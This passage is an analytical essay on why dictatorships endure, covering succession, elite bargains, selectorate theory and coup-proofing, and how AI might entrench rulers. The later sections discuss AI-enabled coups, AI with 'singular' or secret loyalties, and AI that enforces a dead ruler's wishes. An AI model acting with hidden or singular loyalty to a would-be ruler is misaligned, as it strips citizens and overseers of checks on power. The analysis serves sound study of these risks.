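Succession rules can serve some of the same purpose as hereditary succession. Meng, in *Constraining Dictatorship*, compares Tanzania with Guinea, which both began independence with a single party, a legislature and regular elections. Tanzania's constitution limited presidents to two terms and made the vice-president the successor, and its presidents seldom changed who held that post. Guinea had no clear succession procedure, and its president, Ahmed Sékou Touré, left the posts of prime minister and defence minister empty for more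 than half his time in office. When he died in 1984, the army seized power, disbanded the party and abolished the constitution. When Tanzania's president John Magufuli died in office in 2021, his vice-president took the oath two days later.

Meng argues that a rule binds a dictator only if it gives someone else real power. Autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 percent of the time between 1946 and 2008, and 93 percent of autocracies had constitutions, so the mere existence of a party or constitution can't explain why some regimes survive and others don't. A vice-president with a secure post and his own followers can make a succession orderly, but he can also threaten the president. Rulers strong enough to refuse a rule that shares power usually do, so it is hard to tell how much of the stability comes from the rule and how much from an elite that was already strong enough to demand it.

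### What happened after 79 deaths

A dictator's death usually doesn't end the regime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 autocratic leaders who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. They give the main figures in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016).

| Outcome | After a natural death | After any other exit |
|---|---|---|
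| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| New autocracy, where the regime fell | 70% | 54% |

Based on the percentages, about ten of the 79 regimes fell by the following year. Seven of those were followed by another dictatorship and three by democracy.

The same authors have elsewhere given a survival figure of 92 percent, also for 79 deaths but for a period that runs to 2014. That figure counts regimes that persisted after the death, with no stated time limit, whereas the 87 percent figure counts only those still in place the following year. The difference is about four regimes, which may have survived the handover and fallen within months, although a change in the list of cases could also explain the gap. Re: Russia (2023) cites a third figure from their work, 89 percent, for autocracies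 since the end of the Cold War. The conclusion is much the same whichever figure is used.

*When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a summary from Frantz's university, explains that a ruler who dies in office leaves behind people who had chosen not to overthrow him. They still want their jobs and privileges, so they have a strong incentive to agree on a replacement quickly. Islam Karimov had ruled Uzbekistan since independence when he died in September 2016. The constitution gave the interim presidency to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite passed it to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, without visible conflict.

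The comparison with other exits makes a ruler's death look more harmless than it is. Those exits include coups and revolutions, many of which aimed to destroy the regime. Rulers who died in office had also lasted 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways, so their regimes were probably sturdier already. A fairer test compares the same regimes in different years. About 13 percent of them fell by the year after the death, but the five-year figure implies that the rest then fell at only about 3 percent a year. A ruler's death therefore seems to raise the risk of collapse for a while, though from a low level.

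Personalist regimes are more likely to collapse when the leader dies. This happened in 22 percent of highly personalized dictatorships, which lack a strong party or military, compared with 6 percent of institutionalized ones. Frantz gave a similar figure in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), putting the survival rate of personalist regimes at about 80 percent. Recent coups or protests also raised the risk of collapse.

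Even the lower of these risks would add up over time. Suppose each ruler dies in office after 16 years and each death brings a 6 percent chance of collapse. About 69 percent of such regimes would survive a century, but only about 2 percent would survive a thousand years. If the chance were 22 percent, fewer than a quarter would survive a century. These figures leave out every other danger, so succession alone would prevent permanence unless the risk fell much further.

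### The regime survives, but its policies may not

Uzbekistan counts as a case of continuity because the same elite stayed in power. But the dictatorship became noticeably less brutal under Mirziyoyev, who freed political prisoners, dismissed the long-serving security chief and wound down forced labour in the cotton harvest.

Caplan claimed that totalitarian regimes tend to soften when their leaders die, not that they fall. His examples in the Econlib post were the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. Within weeks of Stalin's death, his successors announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners. Several of them had signed death lists for Stalin, but they had also feared being on the next one, which gave them a selfish reason to end the practice.

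Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found a similar pattern in wider data. Repression tends to ease in the five years after a dictator leaves, especially if he had ruled for at least 20 years and held power personally. They suggest that this may partly be a return to normal, since repression also tends to rise towards the end of long reigns. Later rulers can also reverse the easing, as Brezhnev did with much of Khrushchev's liberalization. Less repression does not mean democracy, which followed the exit of only 8 percent of personalist rulers who were 65 or older and had governed for 20 years.

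The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found stronger evidence that individual rulers matter. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) they examined leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth rates shifted after the deaths of autocrats, sometimes up and sometimes down, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no clear effect.

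Jones and Olken's later study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), compares leaders who were assassinated with leaders who survived an attempt. Simply comparing countries before and after an assassination would mislead, because an assassin is more likely to strike in a country that is already unstable. Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded, and concentrated on the 251 in which the attacker used the weapon. From that point, chance largely decided whether the leader died. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded beside where he had been speaking.

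Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt failed. Later changes of leader were also 19 percentage points more likely to follow regular procedures. These effects are large, but most of the countries still did not become democratic.

This need not contradict the study of 79 deaths, in which only about three regimes gave way to democracy within a year, because the two studies compare different things. Jones and Olken compare rulers who are killed with rulers who survive an attack, whereas the other study compares natural deaths with coups and revolts, which are much more disruptive. An autocrat who attracts assassins also often has organised enemies, and his sudden death gives his colleagues no time to agree on an heir, whereas an old ruler's slow decline does. A failed attempt may also provoke a crackdown, which would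 widen the difference in outcomes between successful and failed attempts.

A new ruler can also make things worse. Lenin had allowed private trade in 1921, and Stalin abolished it within a few years of defeating his rivals for the succession. Policy can change even when power passes from father to son. In early 2024 Kim Jong Un formally abandoned peaceful reunification with the South, a central aim of his father and grandfather, and had a monument to it demolished. Each succession is another chance for policy to change, so a totalitarian regime that goes through one every couple of decades is unlikely to stay the same for centuries. Caplan's worry about succession is therefore well founded, even though the regimes themselves usually survive it.

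### How much would a dictator gain by not ageing?

Sandberg based his estimate of four extra years, on top of an average of about 12, on databases of political leaders. He fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard way to estimate how a factor such as age multiplies the risk of an event, and used it to simulate authoritarian rulers who did not age. He gave the result in an interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (2018). He seems never to have published the model, so others can't check which leaders it covered or how it handled deaths from illness.

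According to Sandberg, a dictator's risk of losing power starts high, falls as he gets rid of competitors, and then rises slowly, partly because of age. If the risk were constant, an increase from 12 years to 16 would mean ageing accounts for about a quarter of the risk.

The gain would be much larger for ageing, long-serving personalist rulers, half of whom died in office. If the other risks stayed the same, ending natural death would roughly double such a ruler's remaining time in power.

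Caplan went much further than Sandberg, and put the chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia in 2018 at 80 percent. Over the 65 years since Stalin's death, that implies about a 0.34 percent risk of losing power each year, roughly a fifteenth of the rate at which monarchs lost office in the data of Geddes and colleagues. Stalin was much more secure than a typical king, but 0.34 percent still looks too low, because his closest colleagues had good reason to think he was about to kill them.

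### Longer lives through medicine

AI could help a ruler most directly by speeding up research into ageing. Some rulers are clearly interested. In September 2025 a microphone in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping talking about organ transplants, and Xi said people might live to 150 by the end of the century. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *The Politics of Longevity* links Putin's remarks to a $26 billion Russian state initiative. Alongside that initiative, scientists hope to print human organs by 2030.

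Nyrup's *The Case Against Eternal Life* reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He attributes the rise to ordinary medical advances and to dictators' better methods of keeping power, and associates older dictators with more repression, more international conflict and lower growth.

Life-extending medicine could remove the succession problem only if it became available while the ruler was alive and preserved his mind as well as his body. A ruler who lived to 150 but developed dementia at 90 would make the problem worse. Even a ruler who stayed healthy could die in an accident or be murdered. If his chance of dying were a constant 0.1 percent a year, about that of a young adult in a rich country, he would have even odds of dying within 690 years.

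The greater difficulty is political. An ageless dictator's heirs and ministers could never expect a vacancy and might, in Sandberg's words, "get fed up on waiting". The dictator would have to give them something else to look forward to or ensure that any move against him would fail.

Control of the treatment might do both. If the ruler alone decided who received it, he could offer his generals centuries of life in return for their loyalty, a much larger bribe than any past dictator had available. The bribe would weaken if they could get the treatment abroad, or if a rival promised to keep supplying it. If the treatment needed regular renewal, the ruler would also depend on whoever provided it to stay alive. Stalin had his personal physician arrested a few months before his fatal stroke. An AI doctor would have no relatives to favour, but the ruler would still depend on the people who maintained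 it and checked what it prescribed.

Long life could also make a regime richer. *No Country for Old Men* develops a model in which a dictator who expects a shorter reign runs the economy in a way that lowers growth, and supports the model with data on dictators from 116 countries. That fits Nyrup's finding about older rulers, since an 80-year-old dictator today has few years to plan for. A dictator who expected another three centuries might invest much more, and the regime would then have more to spend on staying in power.

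Whether his policies would stay fixed is less clear. *AGI and Lock-in* lists human immortality as one of several conditions that could together stabilise the world's values by default, because it reduces the drift that comes with new generations. A ruler who lived for centuries could still change his mind, but others would lose the chance to change course that a ruler's death provides.

### An adviser that binds the heirs

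A dictator who expects to die could instead leave behind an AI system that holds his successors to his wishes. *AGI and Lock-in* lists, among the values an institution could preserve, always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted. The dictator's heirs could no longer claim that he would have approved of their reforms if the system could answer that he would not have.

Clear instructions from a ruler have little effect by themselves. In the winter of 1922–23 Lenin, who was seriously ill, dictated notes that urged the party to remove Stalin as general secretary. Party leaders discussed the notes after Lenin's death, kept Stalin in the post and did not publish them. They understood what Lenin wanted but had their own reasons to ignore it. If an AI had been able to voice the notes, ignoring them would have been only slightly more embarrassing.

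Meng's argument about constitutions also applies here. The AI would have to control something the heirs needed, such as promotions, payments or the release of weapons. It would also need protection against all of them acting together, because they may all dislike the policies they most want to abandon. Stalin's successors fought one another for years, yet they agreed almost at once to end the terror against people like themselves. A system would have a better chance of lasting if it divided the heirs than if it threatened them all.

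The founder would have to build this system while he was alive, and he would face the same danger as a president with a strong vice-president. A system powerful enough to restrain his successors could restrain him, or help whichever official ran it. He could keep a personal override, but his heirs would fight over it if it outlasted him, and nobody could correct the system's mistakes if it ended with his death. The people who supply the system with information could also mislead it without changing its goals, for instance by inventing an emergency in which the founder would have made an exception. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes asking several copies of the system that learned the facts from different sources, which would make this deception harder as long as no one group controlled all the sources.

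An AI might be more useful for the narrower task of keeping the ruler's choice of heir secret until he dies and then announcing it. In 1723 the Yongzheng emperor of China wrote down the name of his chosen heir, sealed it in a box and put it behind a plaque in the throne hall. Courtiers could not gather around an heir they could not identify, but everyone would learn the name as soon as the emperor died. His dynasty, the Qing, used versions of the method into the nineteenth century. A dictator's AI could do the same, and could also revise the choice every week. When he died, it could immediately tell the palace guard whom to obey. This would work only if the guard agreed. The Qing court generally did agree, because it already accepted that the throne belonged to the family.

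### A machine that rules in the leader's name

The most complete solution would be to replace the dead ruler with an AI trained to decide as he would have, or with an emulation of him, a scan of his brain detailed enough to run as software. Nobody has yet emulated a human being. An AI trained on his speeches, orders and recorded meetings is much easier to imagine, but it would learn best what he chose to say in front of others.

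Some regimes have already tried to govern on a dead ruler's authority. North Korea's 1998 constitution made Kim Il Sung its eternal president four years after his death. In China, Hua's supporters announced in 1977 that the party would uphold all of Mao's decisions and follow all of his instructions. Deng's allies answered that practice was the test of truth, a principle Mao had also taught, and won the argument by the end of 1978. Mao was no longer alive to dispute their reading of him. If an AI acting in his place had disputed it and had also commanded the police, Deng might have lost.

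Deng's side could still have replied that the machine was faulty or that somebody had tampered with it. Such a ruler would last only if the people or machines that carry out its orders accepted it as genuine, and if no faction could alter it or produce a competing version. It would also have to remain faithful to the original's aims, and whether it would is a question that applies to AI servants in general.

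Even under an AI ruler, succession would not disappear altogether. A regime with foreign rivals would need to replace its ruling AI with a better one from time to time, and each new AI might not share the goals of the last. Whoever trained and approved it would be choosing a successor, possibly with less scrutiny than a Politburo gives a candidate. A world government could perhaps avoid this by halting progress, which is another reason Caplan's two dangers are worse together.

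An emulation of the ruler would bring back an acute form of the heir problem. If it runs while he is alive, he has a named heir that shares his ambition but not his physical frailty. It would be safer for him to keep it switched off until he dies, but then his colleagues would have to switch it on. Stalin's colleagues would have had to restart a man who was planning to purge them, and it is hard to believe that they would have done it. An automatic start would avoid relying on them, but it would work only if the system already controlled enough of the police and army to survive its first day.

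## Rivals within the ruling elite

In Svolik's count, regime insiders removed about two-thirds of the rulers who were forced from power. Whether AI could end this danger depends on what a dictator needs his allies for and why he and they find it so hard to keep a bargain.

### Bargains that nobody enforces

No dictator has yet governed alone. Svolik calls the people whose support a dictator needs to stay in power the "ruling coalition". Bashar al-Assad's in 2000 consisted of his father's old comrades-in-arms, leading businessmen and Ba'ath Party officials. Members of a ruling coalition support the dictator in return for a share of power and its profits. A dictatorship has no independent authority, such as a court in a democracy, that could hold both sides to this agreement, and either side may turn to violence. The coalition's only effective way to stop the dictator from taking more than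 his share is therefore to threaten to replace him.

The threat is imperfect because a rebellion may fail, and failed rebels often die. Suppose an ally values his position at 100, would lose everything in a failed coup, and thinks a coup has a 70 percent chance of success. Rebelling is worth 70 to him, so the dictator can reduce the value of his position to just above 70 without provoking him. If that also weakens the ally, and a coup now has only a 50 percent chance of success, the dictator can reduce it to just above 50. After enough of these steps, a coup has no realistic chance of success.

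An ally who foresaw all of the ruler's moves to take power would rebel at the first one. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the 2009 article that first set out his model, Svolik therefore assumes that allies see these moves only imperfectly. They can't tell whether the ruler replaced the police chief to get a better one or to gain control of the police, and they don't want to risk their lives over a misunderstanding. A ruler who gets away with several such moves may become an established autocrat. Until then he leads what Svolik calls a contested autocracy, in which his allies can still restrain him. Svolik expects few rulers to become established autocrats, since each attempt to gain power might provoke a rebellion.

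Committees and parties can make the ruler's moves easier to see. If a politburo meets on fixed days, its members will notice when he stops calling meetings. But like the succession rules Meng studied, these institutions restrain him only if someone else has real power. For Boix and Svolik (2009), that means his allies could credibly threaten to rebel.

### Stalin before and after the purges

In the 1920s Stalin needed allies. He joined Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev against Leon Trotsky, then Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and turned on Bukharin in 1928–29. Each ally could have stopped Stalin by siding with the previous victim, but understood the danger only when he had too few supporters left.

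The purges of 1936–38 ended what remained of this balance. According to figures Khrushchev gave in 1956, the police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected in 1934. Three of the army's five marshals also died. Stalin could now decide the fate of any Soviet official, and historians treat him as a different kind of ruler from the party leader he had been ten years earlier.

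Stalin stayed in power even after a catastrophic mistake. He had dismissed repeated warnings of a German attack, and about a week after the invasion of June 1941 he withdrew to his house outside Moscow. Members of the Politburo went there to ask him to head a war cabinet. One of them, Anastas Mikoyan, later recalled that Stalin seemed to think they had come to arrest him.

Fear of one another may have kept his lieutenants from combining against him. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which any group can eliminate the rest if it has more combined power, but the survivors can't commit to sparing one another afterwards. Suppose four men have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weaker men have 12 between them, so they can remove the strongest, and they have good reason to because he could beat any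 two of them. The remaining three are then stable, because if two of them removed the third, the weaker of the two would be at the mercy of the stronger.

Acemoglu and colleagues liken the man with 10 to Beria after Stalin's death. The group becomes stable again if a fifth man, who might represent Stalin, joins with a power of 20. The other four have 22 between them, enough to remove him, but the man with 10 won't help because he knows he would be removed next. The remaining three have only 12, which is too little to remove the fifth man without him.

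### The price of loyalty

Selectorate theory explains why supporters desert a dying ruler, and it can also be used to work out how much a healthy ruler must give supporters to keep them loyal. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed it in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The winning coalition is the group of supporters a ruler cannot do without, and the selectorate is the larger pool from which he or a rival could choose them. A rival can offer defectors a great deal to help him take power, but he may choose different people afterwards. If the coalition is small and the pool is large, defectors will probably lose their places, so supporters have a strong reason to stay loyal.

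In a simplified example, a ruler has $1 billion a year to spend, and his supporters value next year's money at 80 percent of this year's. A rival offers to divide one year's whole budget among the supporters he needs. In later years he will pay what the present ruler pays, but each defector will have only a *W*/*S* chance of a place in his coalition, where *W* is the size of the coalition and *S* the size of the pool it is drawn from. To match this offer, the ruler must spend 0.2 / (1 − 0.8*W*/*S*) of his budget on his supporters each year.

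| Essential supporters | Pool they come from | Yearly pay for each | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100,000 | $6,700 | $333 million |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | $21,700 | $217 million |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | $202,000 | $202 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | $20 million | $200 million |
| 10 | 20 | $33 million | $333 million |

With 10,000 supporters, for example, a loyal supporter receives a stream of payments worth about $109,000 today. A defector gets $100,000 in the first year and then a one-in-ten chance of $21,700 each year. Together these are also worth about $109,000 today.

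When a ruler's coalition shrinks from 50,000 to 1,000, each member gets 30 times as much, but the total he pays them falls by about 40 percent and he can keep the difference. Shrinking it further saves him almost nothing, because as long as he needs even one person, a rival can offer that person the whole budget for a year. The payments end only when he needs nobody. They also rise again if very few people are qualified to serve, because a defector would then have a good chance of keeping his job under the rival.

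The example leaves out public goods such as roads and schools. These are important in the full theory because when a ruler's coalition is very large, pleasing it with public goods is cheaper than making private payments. The example also treats all loyalty as something a ruler buys.

### Loyalty formed in war

Some elites stay together even when the regime has little to give them. In *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way studied 20 autocracies since 1900 that grew out of violent social revolutions. On average, these lasted nearly three times as long as other autocracies. About 71 percent survived for at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of the others.

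Levitsky and Way attribute this to the wars such revolutions provoke. Radicals who seize land, attack churches and threaten their neighbours soon face armed enemies at home and abroad. If they survive, the war leaves them with leaders who treat defection as treason and an army the party built from its own fighters. It also destroys the landowners, churches and old officers around whom an opposition could have gathered. Bolivia's revolutionaries of 1952 were more moderate and let the army recover, and the army overthrew them in 1964.

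Radicalism can also destroy a regime. Hungary's communist government of 1919 and the Khmer Rouge both provoked wars they lost. Levitsky and Way include both among the 20, so they did not choose only regimes that had lasted. But a movement strong enough to win a civil war may have been unusually strong from the start, in which case the war explains less of its regime's durability.

This kind of loyalty also fades as the veterans die. Mikhail Gorbachev was born in 1931, well after the Russian civil war, and the colleagues who tried to depose him in August 1991 had no memory of it either. If AI can supply loyalty, it might help a revolutionary regime most in its second or third generation, when the founders' solidarity has worn off.

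### Officials who answer to one person

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove a dictator's need to share power. They consider systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and public administration, along with robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. Today a dictator has to spread power among the many people who do this work, and those people can delay, leak or refuse. AI systems with what they call "singular loyalty" would obey one person or a very small group.

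A state could acquire such systems without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military in a tense rivalry hurries to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone specifying which takes priority when they conflict. In another, a popular president replaces officials with AI that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Some officials resign and the press protests, but the courts allow it. A dictator would face fewer obstacles than this president. Forethought's proposed safeguards, such as buying military AI from several suppliers and requiring several people to approve large operations, are designed for democracies and depend on legislatures, courts and companies that can refuse the ruler.

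After the takeover, the new ruler could replace even the allies who helped him. In terms of selectorate theory, his winning coalition would then have no members, and he would no longer face the problem of sharing power that Svolik describes.

### Taking power and keeping it

Forethought gives far more attention to how a small group could take power than to how it would keep it, which requires different things. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Davidson cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that a military coup succeeds when officers come to believe it already has. Nobody wants to fight for the losing side, so the plotters seize the radio station and announce that they have won. Sometimes they call the generals to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A minority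 of the army can win this way. By the same reasoning, Davidson thinks it would be enough if 10 percent of military AI systems were loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing in a crisis.

To stay in power, the plotters also need to run the country. Davidson mentions soldiers in Ghana who governed so badly that they eventually handed power back, because too many other people would no longer cooperate. He thinks powerful enough AI could replace those people too. But it would have to do most of the country's work, whereas a coup might need only a few battalions of machines. So AI could make coups easier well before it could make the resulting regimes permanent, and for a while dictators might be replaced more often.

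*Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* finds that leaders who extend their own rule while in office tend to last longer than leaders who take power by coup. A sitting president who filled the state with loyal AI would be more like the first group, but nobody knows whether the pattern would hold if AI did the enforcing.

Loyal AI could also protect a ruler against the kind of coup Singh describes. Human guards may change sides once they think the plotters are winning. If AI guards obeyed the ruler whatever the plotters announced on the radio, the plotters would have to defeat or take control of them.

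### Rulers with little left to fear

Loyal AI would seem to help little if a ruler already faces no credible rivals. Coups account for only about 10 percent of exits among the long-serving rulers in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data. If AI prevented all of those coups and left the other risks unchanged, such a ruler's expected remaining time in office would grow by only about 11 percent. Among all dictators, coups account for 68 percent of forced exits, so the same calculation roughly triples the average time before a dictator is forced out. The main effect of loyal AI might therefore be to help more dictators become established, without making established ones last much longer.

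Even so, an established autocrat might want it, because AI staff could in principle be both capable and loyal. The methods that protect a ruler from his colleagues tend to make his government worse, because he promotes people who are no threat to him. Stalin's purge of the officer corps contributed to the Red Army's poor performance against Finland in 1939–40 and against Germany in 1941.

An autocrat's heir might benefit more from a loyal AI workforce than the autocrat himself. An established autocrat's hold on his colleagues is personal, and a successor usually has to build his own. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) analyzed 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, and found that rulers who had not come to power by coup faced an unusually high risk of being overthrown by one at the start of their tenure. An heir who inherited such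 a workforce could avoid this early risk, provided the machines obeyed him too.

### Allies who see it coming

A dictator would have to replace his allies while they could still overthrow him. In 1971 the Ugandan president Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, who responded by taking power. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours they had arrested Sharif and occupied the main state buildings.

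Sudduth models this as the officers' choice between launching a coup now and waiting. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a coup would succeed today and *p*₂ the chance that it would succeed later if there were no purge. A purge of strength *c* lowers the later chance to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The officers will tolerate the purge as long as this is at least *p*₁. If they have a 20 percent chance today and would otherwise recover to 60 percent, the ruler can purge until their later chance falls to 20 percent. If they have a 60 percent chance today and expect no better later, any purge gives them a reason to launch a coup at once.

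The model therefore predicts that dictators purge when their rivals are temporarily weak, and the data support this. Rulers who had just taken power by coup faced a lower risk of another coup for about three years, probably because their victory had shown how many officers supported them. They were also more likely than other rulers to purge the military in their first few years, and some of their victims had helped them take power.

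A plan to replace the whole elite with AI would cut *p*₂ to zero. In Sudduth's model, officers with any chance of success today should rebel first. The plan could also unite rivals who had kept one another in check. In the group with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, the second-strongest man protects the ruler because he expects to be the next victim if the ruler falls. But if loyal AI is about to raise the ruler's power from 20 to 23, the ruler will soon be stronger than all the others combined and will no longer need anyone's protection, so the second-strongest man is in danger whichever side he takes.

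A careful ruler could reduce this risk by waiting until his rivals were weak, for example just after he had defeated a coup, or by using a war to justify rapid automation. He could also hide the purpose of the plan. Forethought expects armies and governments to automate anyway to compete and save money, so an official might welcome AI in his own ministry without asking what would happen once every ministry had it. That would restore the uncertainty that Svolik's argument depends on. The more allies the ruler has, the easier it is for each to wait for someone else to take the risk of opposing him.

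Loyal AI might also close the gap that Musharraf's supporters exploited. Sudduth assumes that a purge takes time to work, because dismissed officers still have followers and their replacements don't yet. An AI commander would not need time to win over AI subordinates. But this helps the ruler only after he has installed the system, and automating an army takes years. Those years would be the elite's best opportunity to act against him, and it might not return. Even with that warning, they might not act. Stalin's colleagues missed several such opportunities.

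### The people who run the machines

Even if the old elite gave up power without resisting, a new one might take its place, because somebody has to run the data centres, train new models and decide which commands the systems accept. Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. In the selectorate example, the ruler has to pay ten indispensable engineers from a pool of 20 as much in total as 50,000 party members from a pool of 100,000.

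Guards chosen for their lack of other loyalties can still turn on their ruler, as happened in medieval Egypt. Its sultans bought enslaved boys from abroad and trained them as soldiers, called Mamluks, expecting them to depend entirely on their master. In 1250 the Mamluks murdered the sultan, and they soon took the throne. The people who control AI systems might have similar ambitions, even if the systems themselves do not.

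A ruler could respond by training more engineers, which would make each of them easier to replace, or by dividing control among teams that watch one another, as Saddam Hussein did with his security services. Both methods need more people, and a divided system is harder for the ruler to command. He could also let AI do the engineering. Forethought thinks the head of an AI project could eventually replace its researchers with systems that answer only to him, and a dictator who ran the project personally could do the same. A dictator who left the project to somebody else would give that person the means to overthrow him, perhaps through AI systems with secret loyalties that no one else could find.

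Concentrating control would also make it more valuable to steal. Svolik cites Machiavelli's contrast between the king of France, who could not take away his barons' privileges without endangering himself, and the Ottoman sultan, whose ministers were his slaves. Machiavelli added that the sultan's state would be hard to conquer but easy to hold afterwards, because no barons would be left to lead a revolt. The same might be true of an AI tyranny. If its machines obeyed whoever held the right credentials, an insider who stole them could take over the whole apparatus intact, and the tyranny would continue under a new ruler.

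A ruling group could also use AI to stay together. The bargains in Svolik's theory fail because no outside authority enforces them, and an AI system might become that authority. It could, for instance, refuse any order to arrest a Politburo member unless a majority of the Politburo approved. An oligarchy with such a system might last longer than a one-man dictatorship, since it would have less need for coups or purges and could replace its leaders one at a time. But everyone involved would have to believe the system was impartial. The dictator and his colleagues would each worry that the other side had tampered with it, and the colleagues would have more reason to worry.

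## Soldiers and police who may refuse orders

A dictator who could do without ministers and party bosses would still need soldiers, police and secret police to arrest and shoot people. These enforcers can overthrow him themselves or refuse to stop a crowd from doing so.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In the standard account, the ruler weighs the risk of a coup against the risk of an uprising. Suppose a small palace guard could never stage a coup but would have only a 60 percent chance of defeating an uprising. A professional army would have a 95 percent chance of defeating one, but a 20 percent chance of seizing power itself. The ruler is safer with the army only if the chance of an uprising is above about 56 percent. The standard account therefore predicts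 that dictators who face serious threats build competent armies and accept a higher risk of coups.

Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev objected in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015) that officers who seize power also inherit the threat the ruler faced, so a grave danger should make them more loyal. Jack Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) argues that the dilemma still exists, but for a different reason. An army can betray a ruler by letting outsiders win as well as by staging a coup. A competent professional army can expect to survive the regime's fall, because the next government will need an army too, so it may decline to save the ruler.

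A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose officers value their present position at 100, would lose all of it if they fought for the ruler and lost, and count shooting their fellow citizens as a loss of 20. For a professional army with a 90 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth 70, so it stands aside if it expects a position worth 80 under the new government. For a guard made up of the ruler's relatives, with only a 60 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth 40. But the new government would imprison them, leaving them with perhaps 10, so they fight. The ruler therefore survives 60 percent of uprisings with the guard and none with the army, even though the army is stronger.

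If the rebels would destroy any army that had served the old regime, professional officers have nothing to gain by standing aside, and the ruler can safely use their skills.

The Arab uprisings of 2011 fit Paine's account fairly well. Egypt's generals let Hosni Mubarak fall and kept the army's budget and businesses. In Syria the Assads had filled the officer corps with members of their own Alawite minority, who feared what a rebel victory would bring, and the army fought on for 13 years. But in late 2024 it hardly resisted the rebels' final advance. Its soldiers were badly paid and no longer expected to win.

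### Coup-proofing and its price

Dictators have long tried to build forces that cannot turn on them. *Coup-Proofing* (1999), by James Quinlivan of the research organisation RAND, describes how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. They gave sensitive commands to relatives and members of their own ethnic or religious group, built a second army to balance the regular one, and had several security agencies watch both. Many rulers also purge officers who become too popular.

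These methods only partly work. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that rival forces make a coup less likely to succeed. But a ruler who creates a new rival force raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, because existing officers see that they are losing their position.

Coup-proofing also makes armies worse at fighting. In the early years of Iraq's war with Iran, Saddam Hussein promoted officers for loyalty, limited their training and kept decisions to himself. Caitlin Talmadge shows in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that he relaxed these controls for some units after serious defeats in 1986, and those units then fought much better. They retook the Faw peninsula in April 1988 in under two days. By 2003 Saddam feared a coup again and would not let most of his army into Baghdad, even to defend it against the Americans.

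Unarmed crowds are easier to fight than a foreign army, so a regime that fears only its own people can do a lot of coup-proofing, even if this makes its army less effective in battle. Romania and Iran both had a favoured force alongside the regular army, but with opposite results.

### Romania, December 1989

Nicolae Ceaușescu treated his secret police, the Securitate, better than the army, whose conscripts he used as cheap labour on farms and building sites. When protests broke out in the city of Timișoara in mid-December, he berated his defence minister, Vasile Milea, for sending soldiers out without live ammunition. On 17 December the soldiers opened fire and killed dozens of people. Ceaușescu thought the protests were under control and left the next day on a state visit to Tehran.

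By 20 December striking workers had filled the centre of Timișoara, and the troops there went back to barracks. Ceaușescu came home and called a rally in Bucharest, where the crowd turned against him on 21 December. That night soldiers, police and Securitate men killed about fifty people in the capital, so his enforcers were still obeying him.

They stopped the next morning. State radio announced that Milea was a traitor and had killed himself. Many officers believed that Ceaușescu had ordered his death, and soldiers began to join the crowds. Milea's replacement, General Victor Stănculescu, had persuaded a doctor to put his healthy leg in plaster, hoping to avoid any further part in the crackdown. Stănculescu sent the troops back to barracks and urged Ceaușescu to leave by helicopter from the roof of the party headquarters. Soldiers had Ceaușescu in custody by that evening and shot him on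 25 December.

The usual count is 162 deaths before Ceaușescu fled and more than 900 in the confused fighting afterwards. The army shot protesters for days and changed sides only after the protests had spread and its commanders had begun to doubt that Ceaușescu would win. The army survived the change of regime, as Paine's argument would predict. Stănculescu became a minister in the new government and did not receive a final prison sentence for the killings in Timișoara until 2008. The Securitate fits Paine's argument less well. It had much more to fear from a new government, which dissolved it within days, yet it did not save Ceaușescu either.

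### Iran, January 2026

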